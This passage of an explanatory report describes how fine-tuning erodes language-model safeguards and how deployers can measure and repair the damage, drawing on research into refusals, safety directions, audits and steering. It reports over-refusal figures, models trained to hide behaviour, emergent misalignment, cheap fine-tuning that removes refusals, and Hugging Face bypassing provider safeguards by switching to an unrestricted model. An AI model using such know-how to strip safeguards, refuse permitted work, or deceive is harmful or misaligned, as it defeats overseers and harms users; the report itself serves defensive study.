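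A tuned model is also harder to patch through its prompt. Microsoft requires customers to keep the system prompt they used in training, because the model might otherwise perform worse than expected. If the pharmacy chain later adds a warning to the prompt, it may have to tune the model again.

### When the model refuses legitimate work

Over-refusal, or declining harmless requests, can come from the model's training, the deployer's own filter or the supplier's filter. A deployer can adjust its own filter. If the model itself is too cautious, a prompt explaining who the users are and what they need may help. For example, a hospital could say that its users are pharmacists who need to know which doses are toxic. Such a prompt won't override the supplier's hard rules, and it may not affect a separate filter that looks for dangerous content.

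Some suppliers offer less restricted models to approved customers. Google, for example, sells versions of three Gemini 4 models for defensive cybersecurity, but only to organisations it has admitted to its Fairwind Program. A company that discovers during an emergency that its model is too restricted may not have time to apply.

A deployer can also lose access because of what its users do. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, OpenAI cuts off the whole organisation's access to the model. A few abusive users could therefore cause everyone who uses the same product to lose access. Since November 2026, Google has offered a partial remedy by letting deployers attach an anonymous identifier for each user to their requests, so that it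 can trace violations to individuals and avoid penalising the whole project.

### Hugging Face's breach logs

In July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use commercial language models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents, although it did not yet know whose agents they were. It wanted the models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, which contained real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the services' safeguards blocked the work because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

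Hugging Face did not name the services, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a DeepLearning.AI article, identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable. That would fit the wide safety margin Anthropic had set for Fable 5's cybersecurity filters.

The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the model ran without safety restrictions. The team used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify the passwords and other credentials the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would usually have expected. The log and the credentials in it never left the company's systems.

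OpenMined argues that the model was capable of helping Hugging Face, but the request was refused because Hugging Face had no accepted way to prove its legitimate purpose to the supplier. OpenMined proposes technical proof of who is asking and where the data came from, which would let a supplier grant a narrow exception. OpenMined is promoting its own technology, but its diagnosis is convincing. The attackers in this case had stolen credentials, however, and an attacker might also use such credentials to pose as an approved customer.

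The case shows that a customer can depend on its supplier's judgement at a critical moment. Hugging Face was held back by the supplier's rules, which customers can't change, and got past them only by leaving the supplier. The case doesn't show that the filters were wrong overall, since they may also stop real attackers, and Hugging Face said that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

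Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and vet a model before an incident, and to make sure it is one they can run themselves. That is easier for a company with its own AI specialists and hardware than for a pharmacy chain, which would have to rent computers and find someone to run the model.

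## How fine-tuning weakens safeguards

Suppose the pharmacy chain fine-tunes its assistant on several hundred good conversations about combining medicines. The advice about paracetamol improves, but the training also changes weights that affect other behaviour, and the assistant may now answer dangerous requests that the original model refused. This can happen even if every example is harmless, and tests about medicines may not reveal it.

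### The 2023 experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the first clear demonstration that fine-tuning weakens safeguards, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat, both now long out of date. They gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of prohibited use, before and after fine-tuning. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the table shows the share that got the worst rating.

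| Fine-tuning examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. The last two rows matter more for an honest deployer, because Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, and a single pass through either one made both models noticeably less safe. Safeguards against malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker ones, so a deployer that tests only one or two subjects could miss the problem.

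These figures are a poor guide to what happens on OpenAI's service today. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o mini through that service on the same two collections. The model became safer on average, while open-weight models became less safe. This is probably because OpenAI had added safeguards to the service, whose logs showed a safety evaluation. No supplier runs such checks when someone fine-tunes downloaded weights.

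### Refusals that depend on the first words

Because a model builds on the text it has already written, an answer that begins "I cannot" usually continues as a refusal. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training changes little beyond these opening words.

In one experiment, researchers made pretrained models with no safety training begin every answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B, and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Google's Gemma-7B. A model can therefore appear safe after learning little more than how to start a refusal.

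The researchers also compared safety-trained models with their pretrained originals at each position in a harmful answer. They used a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities:

*D* = Σ *p*(*w*) log[*p*(*w*)/*q*(*w*)]

Here *p*(*w*) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to *w* as the next fragment, *q*(*w*) is the original model's probability, and the sum runs over all possible fragments. *D* is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. *D* was much larger for the first few fragments than for later ones.

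Fine-tuning changed the same opening fragments most. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that it answered harmfully, from 1.5% to 87.9% after only six updates to the weights. A training method that limited how much those fragments changed reduced the damage, which is stronger evidence of their importance than the measurements alone.

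This may also explain why fine-tuning on harmless examples weakens safeguards. In most of these examples, the response is helpful from the start, so training on them makes the model more likely to begin any response that way.

Developers can try to make safety training affect more than the first words of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a method that made harmful text less likely well after the opening. Across three models, the paper's average measure of how strongly harmful text was suppressed between positions 20 and 100 rose from 3.3 to 9.0. The models also became more resistant to attacks that get past the first words, but this doesn't show that their safeguards would survive fine-tuning.

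### Safety carried by a few directions

Fine-tuning changes billions of weights at once, and researchers call any particular combination of changes a direction. If a model's refusals depend on only a few directions, a small change along one of them could destroy the refusals while leaving the model's other abilities almost intact.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found evidence for this by measuring how sensitive a model's answers are to changes in its weights. For each of *N* examples they calculated the gradient *gᵢ*, the shift in the weights that would make the desired answer more likely, and combined the results into a table:

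*F* = (1/*N*) Σ *gᵢgᵢ*ᵀ

The largest eigenvalue of *F* gives the sensitivity in the most sensitive direction. On average, that direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions.

Training on 100 harmless examples raised the attack success rate from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. In one part of the model's last layer, sensitivity rose 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science questions.

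The fine-tuned model could still identify harmful requests. A signal for refusing them still appeared in its internal activity, but a stronger signal for complying overrode it. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal phrase halved the attack success rate without changing the weights. This fits the finding about opening words, and the two explanations may describe the same weakness.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a theory of why training on an unrelated task, such as mathematics, would affect these directions at all. At first the training may not move the weights along them, but the path bends. A simple calculation shows how. Let *g* be the gradient of the new task's error, *H* a table describing how *g* changes as the weights move, and *η* the size of each training step. After two steps, the weights have moved by approximately

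−2*ηg* + *η*²*Hg*

Suppose *v* is a direction that affects safety, and the new task initially doesn't push the weights along it, so that *v* · *g* = 0. The first term then causes no movement along *v*, but the second causes a movement of *η*²(*v* · *Hg*), which usually isn't zero. If *H* stays roughly constant, this movement grows with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the training about quadruples it.

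Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of drift in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*. They trained a copy of a model on harmful answers, then subtracted the original model's weights from the copy's to get a "danger direction". When they fine-tuned the original on harmless examples, its weights moved steadily in the danger direction in all six combinations of model and dataset.

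Safety did not decline at the same pace as the drift. When Qwen3-8B was trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 early in training, when the drift was fastest, then dropped below 1 as the drift slowed. A deployer that checks the model early could therefore underestimate the later damage.

These findings are hard to turn into a simple test for damage. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, identified a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing and compared it between published derivatives and their originals. A similarity of 1 means the pattern hadn't changed direction. One coding model, Sushi-Coder, had a similarity of 0.97 but lost 13.5 points out of 100 on safety, while another, code-instruct, had a similarity of 0.41 but lost only 3.1 points.

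### Harmless examples that resemble harmful ones

Some harmless fine-tuning examples weaken safeguards far more than others. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) studied models that answer spoken questions. They measured how closely each harmless recording resembled the nearest harmful request, then fine-tuned models on the closest recordings.

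For one model, Kimi-Audio, the attack success rate rose from 4.62% to 87.12% after training on the quarter of the recordings whose wording was closest to harmful requests, but only to 5.38% after training on a random quarter. Training on the recordings furthest from harmful requests preserved the models' safety.

Such examples probably have this effect because they teach the model to help with requests very similar to those it learned to refuse in safety training. The pharmacy chain could easily have examples like this. A pharmacist who asks how much paracetamol is toxic needs an answer, but the question closely resembles one from a person planning to harm themselves.

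But overlap can't be the whole explanation. When another model, Audio Flamingo 3, was fine-tuned on the closest quarter of examples by its own measure of similarity, the attack success rate was 14.81%, hardly more than the 13.85% from a random quarter. Guo and colleagues instead ranked text examples by how strongly their gradients conflict with safety, and found that the most conflicting, the least conflicting and a random selection all did comparable damage. Choosing examples carefully can prevent some of the worst losses, but it doesn't guarantee that the safeguards will survive.

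### How much safety published models lose

Laboratory experiments show what fine-tuning can do, but not what usually happens to the models people publish. To find out, Han and Takahashi audited derivatives on Hugging Face. They scored each model's safety as 100 minus its percentage attack success rate, averaged over five sets of harmful requests, and compared the score with the original model's.

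The eight models based on Llama-3.2-1B lost an average of 4.9 points on safety. But one of the eight is the pretrained Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta had never trained to follow instructions, so it isn't a fine-tuned version of the instruction-following model. It scored 17.5 points lower than that model. Without it, the average loss is about 3.1 points. Of the other seven, six became less safe and one improved by 6.2 points.

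The table leaves out that pretrained model. Each figure is the number of points lost, so a negative number means an improvement. A loss in the over-refusal column means the derivatives refused more harmless requests.

| Original model | Derivatives | Safety, average | Safety, range | Over-refusal, average | General ability, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 7 | 3.1 | −6.2 to 14.2 | −2.4 | 9.0 |
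| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | −0.7 | −18.5 to 13.5 | 20.1 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4 | −1.4 | −11.9 to 13.3 | 3.8 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | 2.3 | −1.6 to 6.4 | 3.5 | 8.5 |

The 19 derivatives lost only 1.2 points of safety on average. Twelve became less safe and seven became safer, but three lost more than 13 points. Two of these were coding models, Sushi-Coder and LeetCoder, whose publishers' descriptions included no safety warnings. The third, Aegis-SFT-DPO, lost 14.2 points even though its training data came from a collection about content safety, so a deployer can't tell from a model's purpose whether it is still safe.

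General ability usually suffered more than safety. Some of the apparent safety gains also came with large losses elsewhere. Qwen3-1.7B-FC, which its developers had tuned to use software tools, gained 18.5 points on safety but lost 29.7 on over-refusal, because it had become more likely to refuse both harmful and harmless requests. If the pharmacy chain's assistant began refusing ordinary questions about medicines, that would be a new fault.

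The audit's averages don't describe Hugging Face as a whole, because Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models by hand, including some whose publishers had deliberately weakened the safeguards. Another important limit is disagreement among the three AI models that judged the answers. All three agreed on only 22.4% of the roughly 276,000 answers checked from models with the researchers' proposed patch.

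Some of the results are also hard to believe, so the audit probably missed some damage. A Llama model whose refusals someone had deliberately removed lost only 1.9 points, and a larger "uncensored" one scored 3.8 points safer than its original.

### Why some experiments find much larger losses

Much of the difference between the loss of 3 points and Kimi-Audio's rise of more than 80 comes from the choice of training data. Roh and colleagues got the highest figure by selecting the recordings most likely to cause trouble, while training on the random quarter raised the attack success rate by less than one percentage point. People who publish models rarely select the data closest to harmful requests.

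Every model in the audit also had a system prompt that told it to refuse unsafe requests. In the audio experiments, a safety prompt alone cut the attack success rate to near zero. The audit may therefore understate the danger in products without such a prompt.

The models also differed widely in how safe they were before fine-tuning. Kimi-Audio gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests, so it had a lot of room to get worse. The original Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 55.8 out of 100 in the audit, which means it already failed about 44% of the time.

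The measured effect also depends on the test. On a second set of harmful requests, the figure for the version of Kimi-Audio that reached 87.12% rose only from 14.16% to 26.30%.

The large losses still matter. Guo and colleagues found severe damage even with randomly chosen text examples. A deployer should expect a modest loss but test for a large one, using its product's actual system prompt. It should also repeat the tests, because one good result may be luck. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports widely varying results from five versions of GPT-4o mini that differed only in the random numbers used during training.

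### Leaving out risky examples

A deployer can reduce the damage by finding the riskiest training examples and leaving them out. Wang and colleagues calculate a risk score for each example by simulating one small training step. They measure how far the step moves the weights in the danger direction and subtract how far it moves them in a safety direction, which they get from a copy of the model with extra safety training:

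risk = Σ*ₘ* (*uₘ* · *dₘ* − *uₘ* · *sₘ*)

For each part *m* of the model that training changes, *uₘ* is the change the example causes, *dₘ* is the danger direction and *sₘ* is the safety direction, all scaled to length 1. Without this scaling, examples with short answers tend to get misleadingly high scores.

To test the scores, the researchers trained separate copies of Qwen3-8B on five groups of 1,000 Dolly examples, ranked by risk. From the highest-risk group to the lowest, the attack success rates were 71.27%, 29.45%, 10.18%, 7.27% and 2.55%. The rate fell with every step down the ranking in 10 of 12 such comparisons.

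Calculating the scores requires a model's weights, but a deployer may be able to use scores from a different model than the one it wants to tune. Scores from Qwen3-8B also worked on the larger Qwen3-32B, where the riskiest group led to a rate of 28.91% and the safest to 2.00%. They worked less well on a Llama model, where even the safest group led to a rate of 28.00%. A customer tuning a closed model could try scores from an open-weight one, but shouldn't rely on them.

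The main experiments measured safety, not how well each model learned the intended task, so it is unclear how much leaving out risky examples would hurt that learning. It could hurt the pharmacy chain's assistant a lot, because conversations about overdoses may get the worst scores but also teach the assistant to give the right warning.

Instead of removing examples, a deployer can add some that show the model refusing harmful requests. Qi and colleagues tried this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 Turbo and the Alpaca examples. The share of answers with the worst rating fell from 31.8% to 21.8% with 250 added refusals, 19.7% with 500, and 22.1% with 1,000. It never returned to the original 5.5%. A supplier's screening may also reject these refusal examples.

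### Training more gently

Both the data and the training method affect how much fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards. In the 2023 experiments with Llama-2, larger training steps and smaller batches of examples generally weakened safeguards more. Guo and colleagues found that training a small adapter instead of all the weights limited the early loss of refusals, but that this protection weakened as training data increased.

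A deployer can also stop training early. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested whether this prevents emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on narrow bad examples. They trained GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models on code with security flaws and compared them with copies trained on secure code. GPT-4o became misaligned, but only two of the 12 open-weight models did so in both of their training runs.

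The researchers saved versions of the open-weight models every five steps and looked for the last one without significant misalignment. In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, that version had learned an average of 93% of the task. It had learned at least 90% in five of those runs, and 87% and 75% in the other two. A deployer might accept a 7% loss, but a model that has learned only 75% of a correction may still give too many dangerous answers.

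The researchers could not get intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so they reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to 3% of its previous value. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

These percentages may not carry over to other tasks, because the task here was writing insecure code. Stopping early was less reliable with medical training data, where it avoided the related problem of a broader tendency to give untruthful answers in 67% of cases.

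Stopping fine-tuning early is also less certain to protect refusals. Refusals can collapse within a few updates on harmful examples, and after only 100 examples even when those are harmless. The experiment by Wang and colleagues is more encouraging, since most of the safety loss came late in training. A deployer therefore can't rely on a fixed stopping point. It has to test several saved versions on both the fault it wants to correct and a broad set of harmful and harmless requests, then choose the best compromise.

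Returning to a version saved before the damage is easy with an open-weight model, because the deployer can save as many versions as it likes. Customers of a closed model have fewer versions to choose from. In the 2025 experiments with GPT-4o mini, OpenAI's service kept only the versions from the end of the last three passes through the training examples. If the damage had happened during an earlier pass, the customer would have had to train the model again with fewer passes.

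## Repairing open-weight models after release

Suppose the pharmacy chain downloads a model that a stranger has fine-tuned for medical questions. The model gives good advice about medicines, but it also answers dangerous requests that the original model refused. The chain can't go back to a version saved before the damage unless the publisher released one, and it may never see the training examples. But the chain has the weights, so it can change them, or change the model's internal activity while the model runs, without anyone's permission.

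### An adapter taken from the original model

Han and Takahashi audited published derivatives and also tested a repair, the Safety Direction Adapter. It takes information about safety from the original model and adds it to the derivative. The repairer needs the original model and several thousand harmful and harmless prompts, but not the derivative's training data.

The repairer runs each prompt through the original model and records its internal activity, a long list of numbers, just before it starts to answer. They average the lists for the harmful prompts, do the same for the harmless ones, and subtract the second average from the first. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction *v* that separates the two kinds of request. In the version that Han and Takahashi favour, each layer has its own direction. The adapter then changes the tables of weights *W* that write each layer's results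 into the internal activity:

Δ*W* = *λv*(*v*ᵀ*W*)

Here *v*ᵀ*W* picks out the part of the layer's output that lies along *v*, and the adapter adds *λ* times that part back to the output. If *λ* is 0.2, an output of 10 along *v* becomes 12, and the rest of the output stays the same. The correction for a 4,096-by-4,096 table of weights needs only 8,192 numbers.

Finding the directions for a small model takes one or two minutes on a single graphics processor and requires no training. The repairer can then attach the same adapter to any model derived from the original, and detach it if it causes trouble.

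The table shows average scores out of 100 for Llama-3.2-1B and its derivatives. Higher is better on every test, so a higher over-refusal score means fewer refusals of harmless requests.

| Test | Original model | Derivatives | Derivatives with the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 |
| Misuse for cyberattacks | 61.0 | 56.1 | 59.1 |
| Over-refusal | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 |
| General ability | 16.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
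| Overall | 40.2 | 36.1 | 38.4 |

The adapter raised safety by 8.5 points before rounding, which put the derivatives above the original model. Overall, it recovered 2.3 of the 4.2 points the derivatives had lost. Most of the remaining gap is in general ability, which the adapter did not restore at all. The eight derivatives include the pretrained Llama-3.2-1B, which makes the average losses larger than they would be for the fine-tuned models alone.

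The trade-offs were worse for the four derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B, whose main fault was too much caution. Their over-refusal score had already dropped by 20.1 points, and the adapter lowered it by another 1.9, though it raised safety by 3.5 points and resistance to cyber misuse by 9.0. Overall, the adapter recovered 2.8 of the 7.7 points lost.

A stronger version, which applied a single direction throughout the model with *λ* at 1, improved resistance to cyber misuse by 26.8 points. But it cut the over-refusal score to 4.6, meaning the models refused about 95% of the harmless test requests.

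Tests on larger models were less encouraging. Four derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B gained 1.3 points on safety and 0.6 overall, a tenth of what they had lost. Four derivatives of Qwen3.5-27B gained 5.6 points on safety but lost 7.6 on over-refusal, and ended up slightly worse overall.

The averages also hide large differences between derivatives. Among the small Llama models, Aegis-SFT-DPO gained 6.5 points overall, while three others lost 1.1 to 2.0. Sushi-Coder, a Qwen derivative that had lost 13.5 points on safety, gained only 0.1 overall.

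The choice of harmless prompts caused some of the damage. The standard set included exam questions and harmless requests that sound alarming, so subtracting their average pushed the adapter away from answering such prompts. When Han and Takahashi used ordinary instructions instead, Vikhr-Instruct, one of the Llama models that had got worse, went from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 0.5. The same change raised a Qwen derivative's overall gain from 0.2 to 2.8 points, but reduced its safety gain from 4.6 to 1.6.

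Han and Takahashi used different prompts to build and test the adapter, but took both sets from the same collections, so the gains may be smaller on unfamiliar requests. They did not test attacks optimised against the repaired model. Their scores also depend on the AI judges. Using a single judge instead of a majority of three can turn the small models' average safety gain into a loss. In one case the majority's verdict changed from refusal to acceptance even though the model declined to help both times. Han and Takahashi therefore advise deployers to test each model with and without the adapter before releasing it.

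### A learned prefix

A repairer can also add something to the model's input and leave the weights unchanged. A language model turns each fragment of text into a vector, a list of numbers, before processing it. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch made of extra vectors placed in front of the user's text. The patch works much like a system prompt, except that its vectors don't have to match real words, so training can adjust them in small steps.

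Arif and colleagues' patch for Llama-2-7B consists of 50 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, or 204,800 numbers in total. This adds about 0.003% to the model's size of about 7 billion weights. The patch file takes up 4.7 megabytes, compared with 13 gigabytes for the whole model.

To train the prefix, the repairer needs a second, safer model for the patched model to imitate. The prefix's vectors start as an encoding of a short instruction to be safe. The first stage of training adjusts them to make the patched model more likely to give the safer model's answers. This keeps the text fluent but improves safety only a little.

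The second stage uses direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt. One answer, *y*₁, comes from the safer model, and the other, *y*₂, from the unpatched model. For each pair, the computer calculates

*r* = log[*p*⁺(*y*₁)/*p*(*y*₁)] − log[*p*⁺(*y*₂)/*p*(*y*₂)]

where *p* is an answer's probability without the patch and *p*⁺ its probability with it. Training adjusts the vectors to increase *r*. If the patch doubles the probability of the safer answer and halves that of the other, *r* is log 4, or about 1.39. Arif and colleagues left out pairs in which the "safer" answer was still unsafe or only slightly better, since these would teach the wrong lesson.

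In one experiment, three models received 120 sentence openings that tend to draw toxic language, such as insults and threats. Each model continued each opening five times. The table shows the share of openings that led to at least one toxic continuation, and each model's accuracy on a broad knowledge test.

| Model | No patch | Written instruction to be safe | Learned prefix | Knowledge, before and after the prefix |
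|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 92.5% | 83.1% | 18.3% | 45.7% → 45.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 85.8% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 66.0% → 65.9% |
| Aya-23-8B | 88.3% | 90.3% | 1.7% | 49.4% → 44.0% |

The written instruction did little, while the prefix made a large difference. The two Llama models kept nearly all their knowledge. Aya-23 had the biggest drop in toxicity but also lost the most knowledge. Its accuracy on computer security questions fell from 66% to 52%.

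Prefixes trained to make a model refuse harmful requests scored even better, cutting the attack success rate from about 70% to zero in three models, each tested on 320 requests. But all the requests were harmful, so a model that refused everything would get the same score. The pharmacy chain would have to test such a prefix on ordinary questions about medicines before trusting it.

These patches interfere with one another, so anyone who adds a new one has to retest all the old ones. In a stricter test with 25 continuations per opening, Llama-2-7B with a prefix trained only against toxicity still produced toxic continuations for 43% of openings. Arif and colleagues then trained the same prefix to reduce gender bias, mixing in old examples to preserve the first repair, but the figure rose to 58%. After a third round of training, on refusing harmful requests, it reached 85%. Averaging separately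 trained prefixes was even worse, leaving toxicity about as common as with no patch.

Ordinary customers of a closed model can't install a prefix of 50 vectors that don't stand for words, because they send text and the company's computers turn it into vectors. They can't train the prefix either, because that requires calculations that run back through the model's weights. The developer could do both on its own machines.

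The safer model, however, can be closed, because the repairer needs only its answers, and it can come from a different family. With a prefix trained on answers from a safer version of itself, Llama-2-7B produced toxic text for 18.3% of openings. The rate was 8.3% with answers from a safer Aya-23 and 5.0% with answers from a safer Llama-3. An outsider can therefore make such a patch without help from the company that trained the faulty model.

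### Retraining a reasoning model

Some faults call for changing the weights through further training. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) did this for VibeThinker-3B in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. VibeThinker-3B is a small open-weight reasoning model that writes out its working before it answers. Reasoning training had made it good at mathematics, but 15.4% of its responses to harmful requests were unsafe, compared with 10.5% for Qwen2.5-3B, the model it was built on. Latif and colleagues counted unsafe working as well as unsafe answers, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can read both.

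Their method tries out random changes. In each round, the computer makes 30 copies of the model, adds slightly different random noise to each copy's weights, and has the copies answer prompts from a set of 15 harmful and 15 harmless requests. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, grades the responses. For harmful requests, the answer counts for 75% of the grade and the working for 25%. For harmless requests, the grade depends on how helpful the answer is, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. The weights *θ* then move towards the changes that scored well:

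*θ*ₙₑᵥᵥ = *θ* + *αg* − *αλ*(*θ* − *θ*₀)

Here *g* combines the random changes according to their scores, and *α* sets the step size. The last term pulls the weights back towards their starting values, *θ*₀, with strength *λ*, to protect what the model could already do. This approach needs no more graphics memory than running the model, which matters to a repairer without a large computer.

During training, the model also had a system prompt that told it to refuse harmful requests. The prompt made safe answers more common, so that there were some to reward. Latif and colleagues removed it for the final test because people who download the model may not use one.

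The final test used 200 harmful prompts, with eight responses to each. The repair cut the share of unsafe responses from 15.4% to 9.9%, about the same as Qwen2.5-3B. Accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 92.5%, a difference of one problem. Without the pull towards the starting weights, the unsafe share fell only to 13.8%, a drop that could be due to chance.

This result is promising, but it comes from one model and one training run. The same Claude model graded responses in both training and testing, so the repaired model may partly have learned to satisfy that judge. Latif and colleagues had also checked earlier versions against the test prompts, and they acknowledge that the repair still needs a proper test for over-refusal. The repair also took more computation than its 30 prompts might suggest, because training generated 90,000 responses for the judge to grade.

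For some models, a deployer can reduce unsafe answers by turning reasoning off. Latif and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning on and off, using the same weights. In the 1.7-billion-weight model, 40.8% of final answers to harmful requests were unsafe with reasoning on and 31.7% with it off. In the largest model, the gap was only 1.7 points, which could be chance. A pharmacy assistant that mostly looks up ingredients might lose little without reasoning, but a model that people download for its mathematics would no longer serve its main purpose.

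### Steering the model while it runs

In activation steering, an operator adjusts a model's internal activity as it writes, without changing its weights. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, used it to make models more honest.

The researchers wrote 50 scenarios in which the model had supposedly made a mistake, such as missing a security hole while reviewing code, and the affected user asked about it. The model answered each question twice, once instructed to tell the truth and once instructed to deflect. The researchers recorded its internal activity both times and calculated a direction *v*, of length 1, that separates honest answers from dishonest ones, and a boundary *m* between them.

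As the steered model reads or writes each fragment of text, the software measures how far its internal activity *h* lies along *v*. If this position, *ρ*, is on the dishonest side of the boundary, the software moves it to a target *s* on the honest side:

*h*′ = *h* + (*s* − *ρ*)*v* if *ρ* < *m*; otherwise *h*′ = *h*

For example, with a boundary of 2 and a target of 5, a fragment at 1 moves to 5 and a fragment at 3 stays at 3.

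Steering also helped with emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data lowered its score on MASK, a standard test of honesty, from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering the fine-tuned model raised the score to 79.4%. Herbster and colleagues had calculated the steering direction from the model before the bad fine-tuning. A deployer that distrusts a derivative model could therefore steer it with a direction taken from a trusted original.

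The technique can also help with diagnosis. In tests on models that other researchers had trained to hide a particular behaviour, an automated investigator that could steer the model towards honesty found the behaviour in 80% to 90% of cases. The rate with an earlier steering tool was about 40%.

Steering can damage other abilities. A simpler method that pushed every fragment by the same amount lowered scores on three general tests and made the model repeat itself in long conversations. Moving only the fragments on the wrong side of the boundary reduced the repetition but still hurt general ability on Llama, because the activity for many ordinary prompts also fell on the "dishonest" side. A gentler variant, which moved fragments further the deeper they were on the wrong side, preserved ability best and raised the misaligned model's honesty score to 74.6%.

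Users don't always want a more honest model. In a version of the game Among Us, in which impostors win by lying to the other players, steering the models playing impostors towards honesty raised the other side's share of wins from 49% to 95%. This is strong evidence that steering works, but the same change would ruin the game for anyone who had asked the model to play an impostor.

Earlier studies found that prompting or fine-tuning worked better than steering. Herbster and colleagues attribute much of the difference between those results and their own to more specific training examples and careful choice of layer, so a deployer with poor examples shouldn't expect the same gains. Steering also requires access to the model's internal activity, which customers of a closed model don't have. And steering leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who copies them without the steering software gets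 the unrepaired model.

### Choosing a repair

These repair methods are hard to compare because researchers usually test them on different models with different judges. *SafeTune*, a software library, runs the same tests on dozens of them. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) describe the library in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* and sort the methods by when they act. Which methods are possible often depends on what the repairer has available.

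| Repair | What the repairer needs | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the finished weights | The faulty model, its original and a safer version | New weights, usually within seconds |
| Repeat the fine-tuning with added protection | The original model and the fine-tuning examples | New weights, after hours of training |
| Train against harmful answers | The faulty model, examples to unlearn and examples to keep | New weights, after further training |
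| Steer internal activity | The faulty model and contrasting examples | The same weights, plus software that must run with them |

A company that fine-tuned its own model can use any of these methods. The pharmacy chain uses a model that someone else fine-tuned, so it can't repeat the fine-tuning unless the publisher released the training examples.

Seth and colleagues fine-tuned four models on harmless data from up to five subjects and measured how often the models refused harmful requests, averaged over seven tests. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics examples lowered its refusal rate only slightly, from 80.3% to 77.5%. A quick patch to the finished weights raised the rate to 96.7%, more than either repeating the fine-tuning with protection or training against harmful answers did. Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on programming examples cut its refusal rate from 78.1% to 13.6%. The quick patch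 brought the rate back to 68.0%, repeating the fine-tuning with protection to 89.0%, and training against harmful answers to 99.1%.

The quick patch is a sensible first attempt but may not be enough for a badly damaged model. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. A refusal rate far above the original model's may also mean that the repaired model is too cautious. Tests of other abilities can expose worse failures, such as one repair that reduced accuracy on mathematics problems to zero.

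The strength of a patch matters as much as the choice of method. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. The model's refusal rate on one set of harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, while its score on a medical exam barely changed. They then patched the model by adding the difference in weights between a safer model and the original version of that safer model. At full strength, the patch lowered the refusal rate further, to 13.5%, and the exam score to 20.7%, which is worse than guessing on four-option questions. At a fifth of that strength, it raised the refusal rate from 57.5% to 72.0%, and the exam score stayed at 50.0%.

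Even at the right strength, the repair recovered only about half of the lost refusals. When asked about taking controlled drugs from a hospital cabinet without leaving a record, the repaired model clearly refused, whereas the damaged model had answered with a repeated stock sentence. But the repaired model did not improve on every one of the 18 questions the researchers examined individually.

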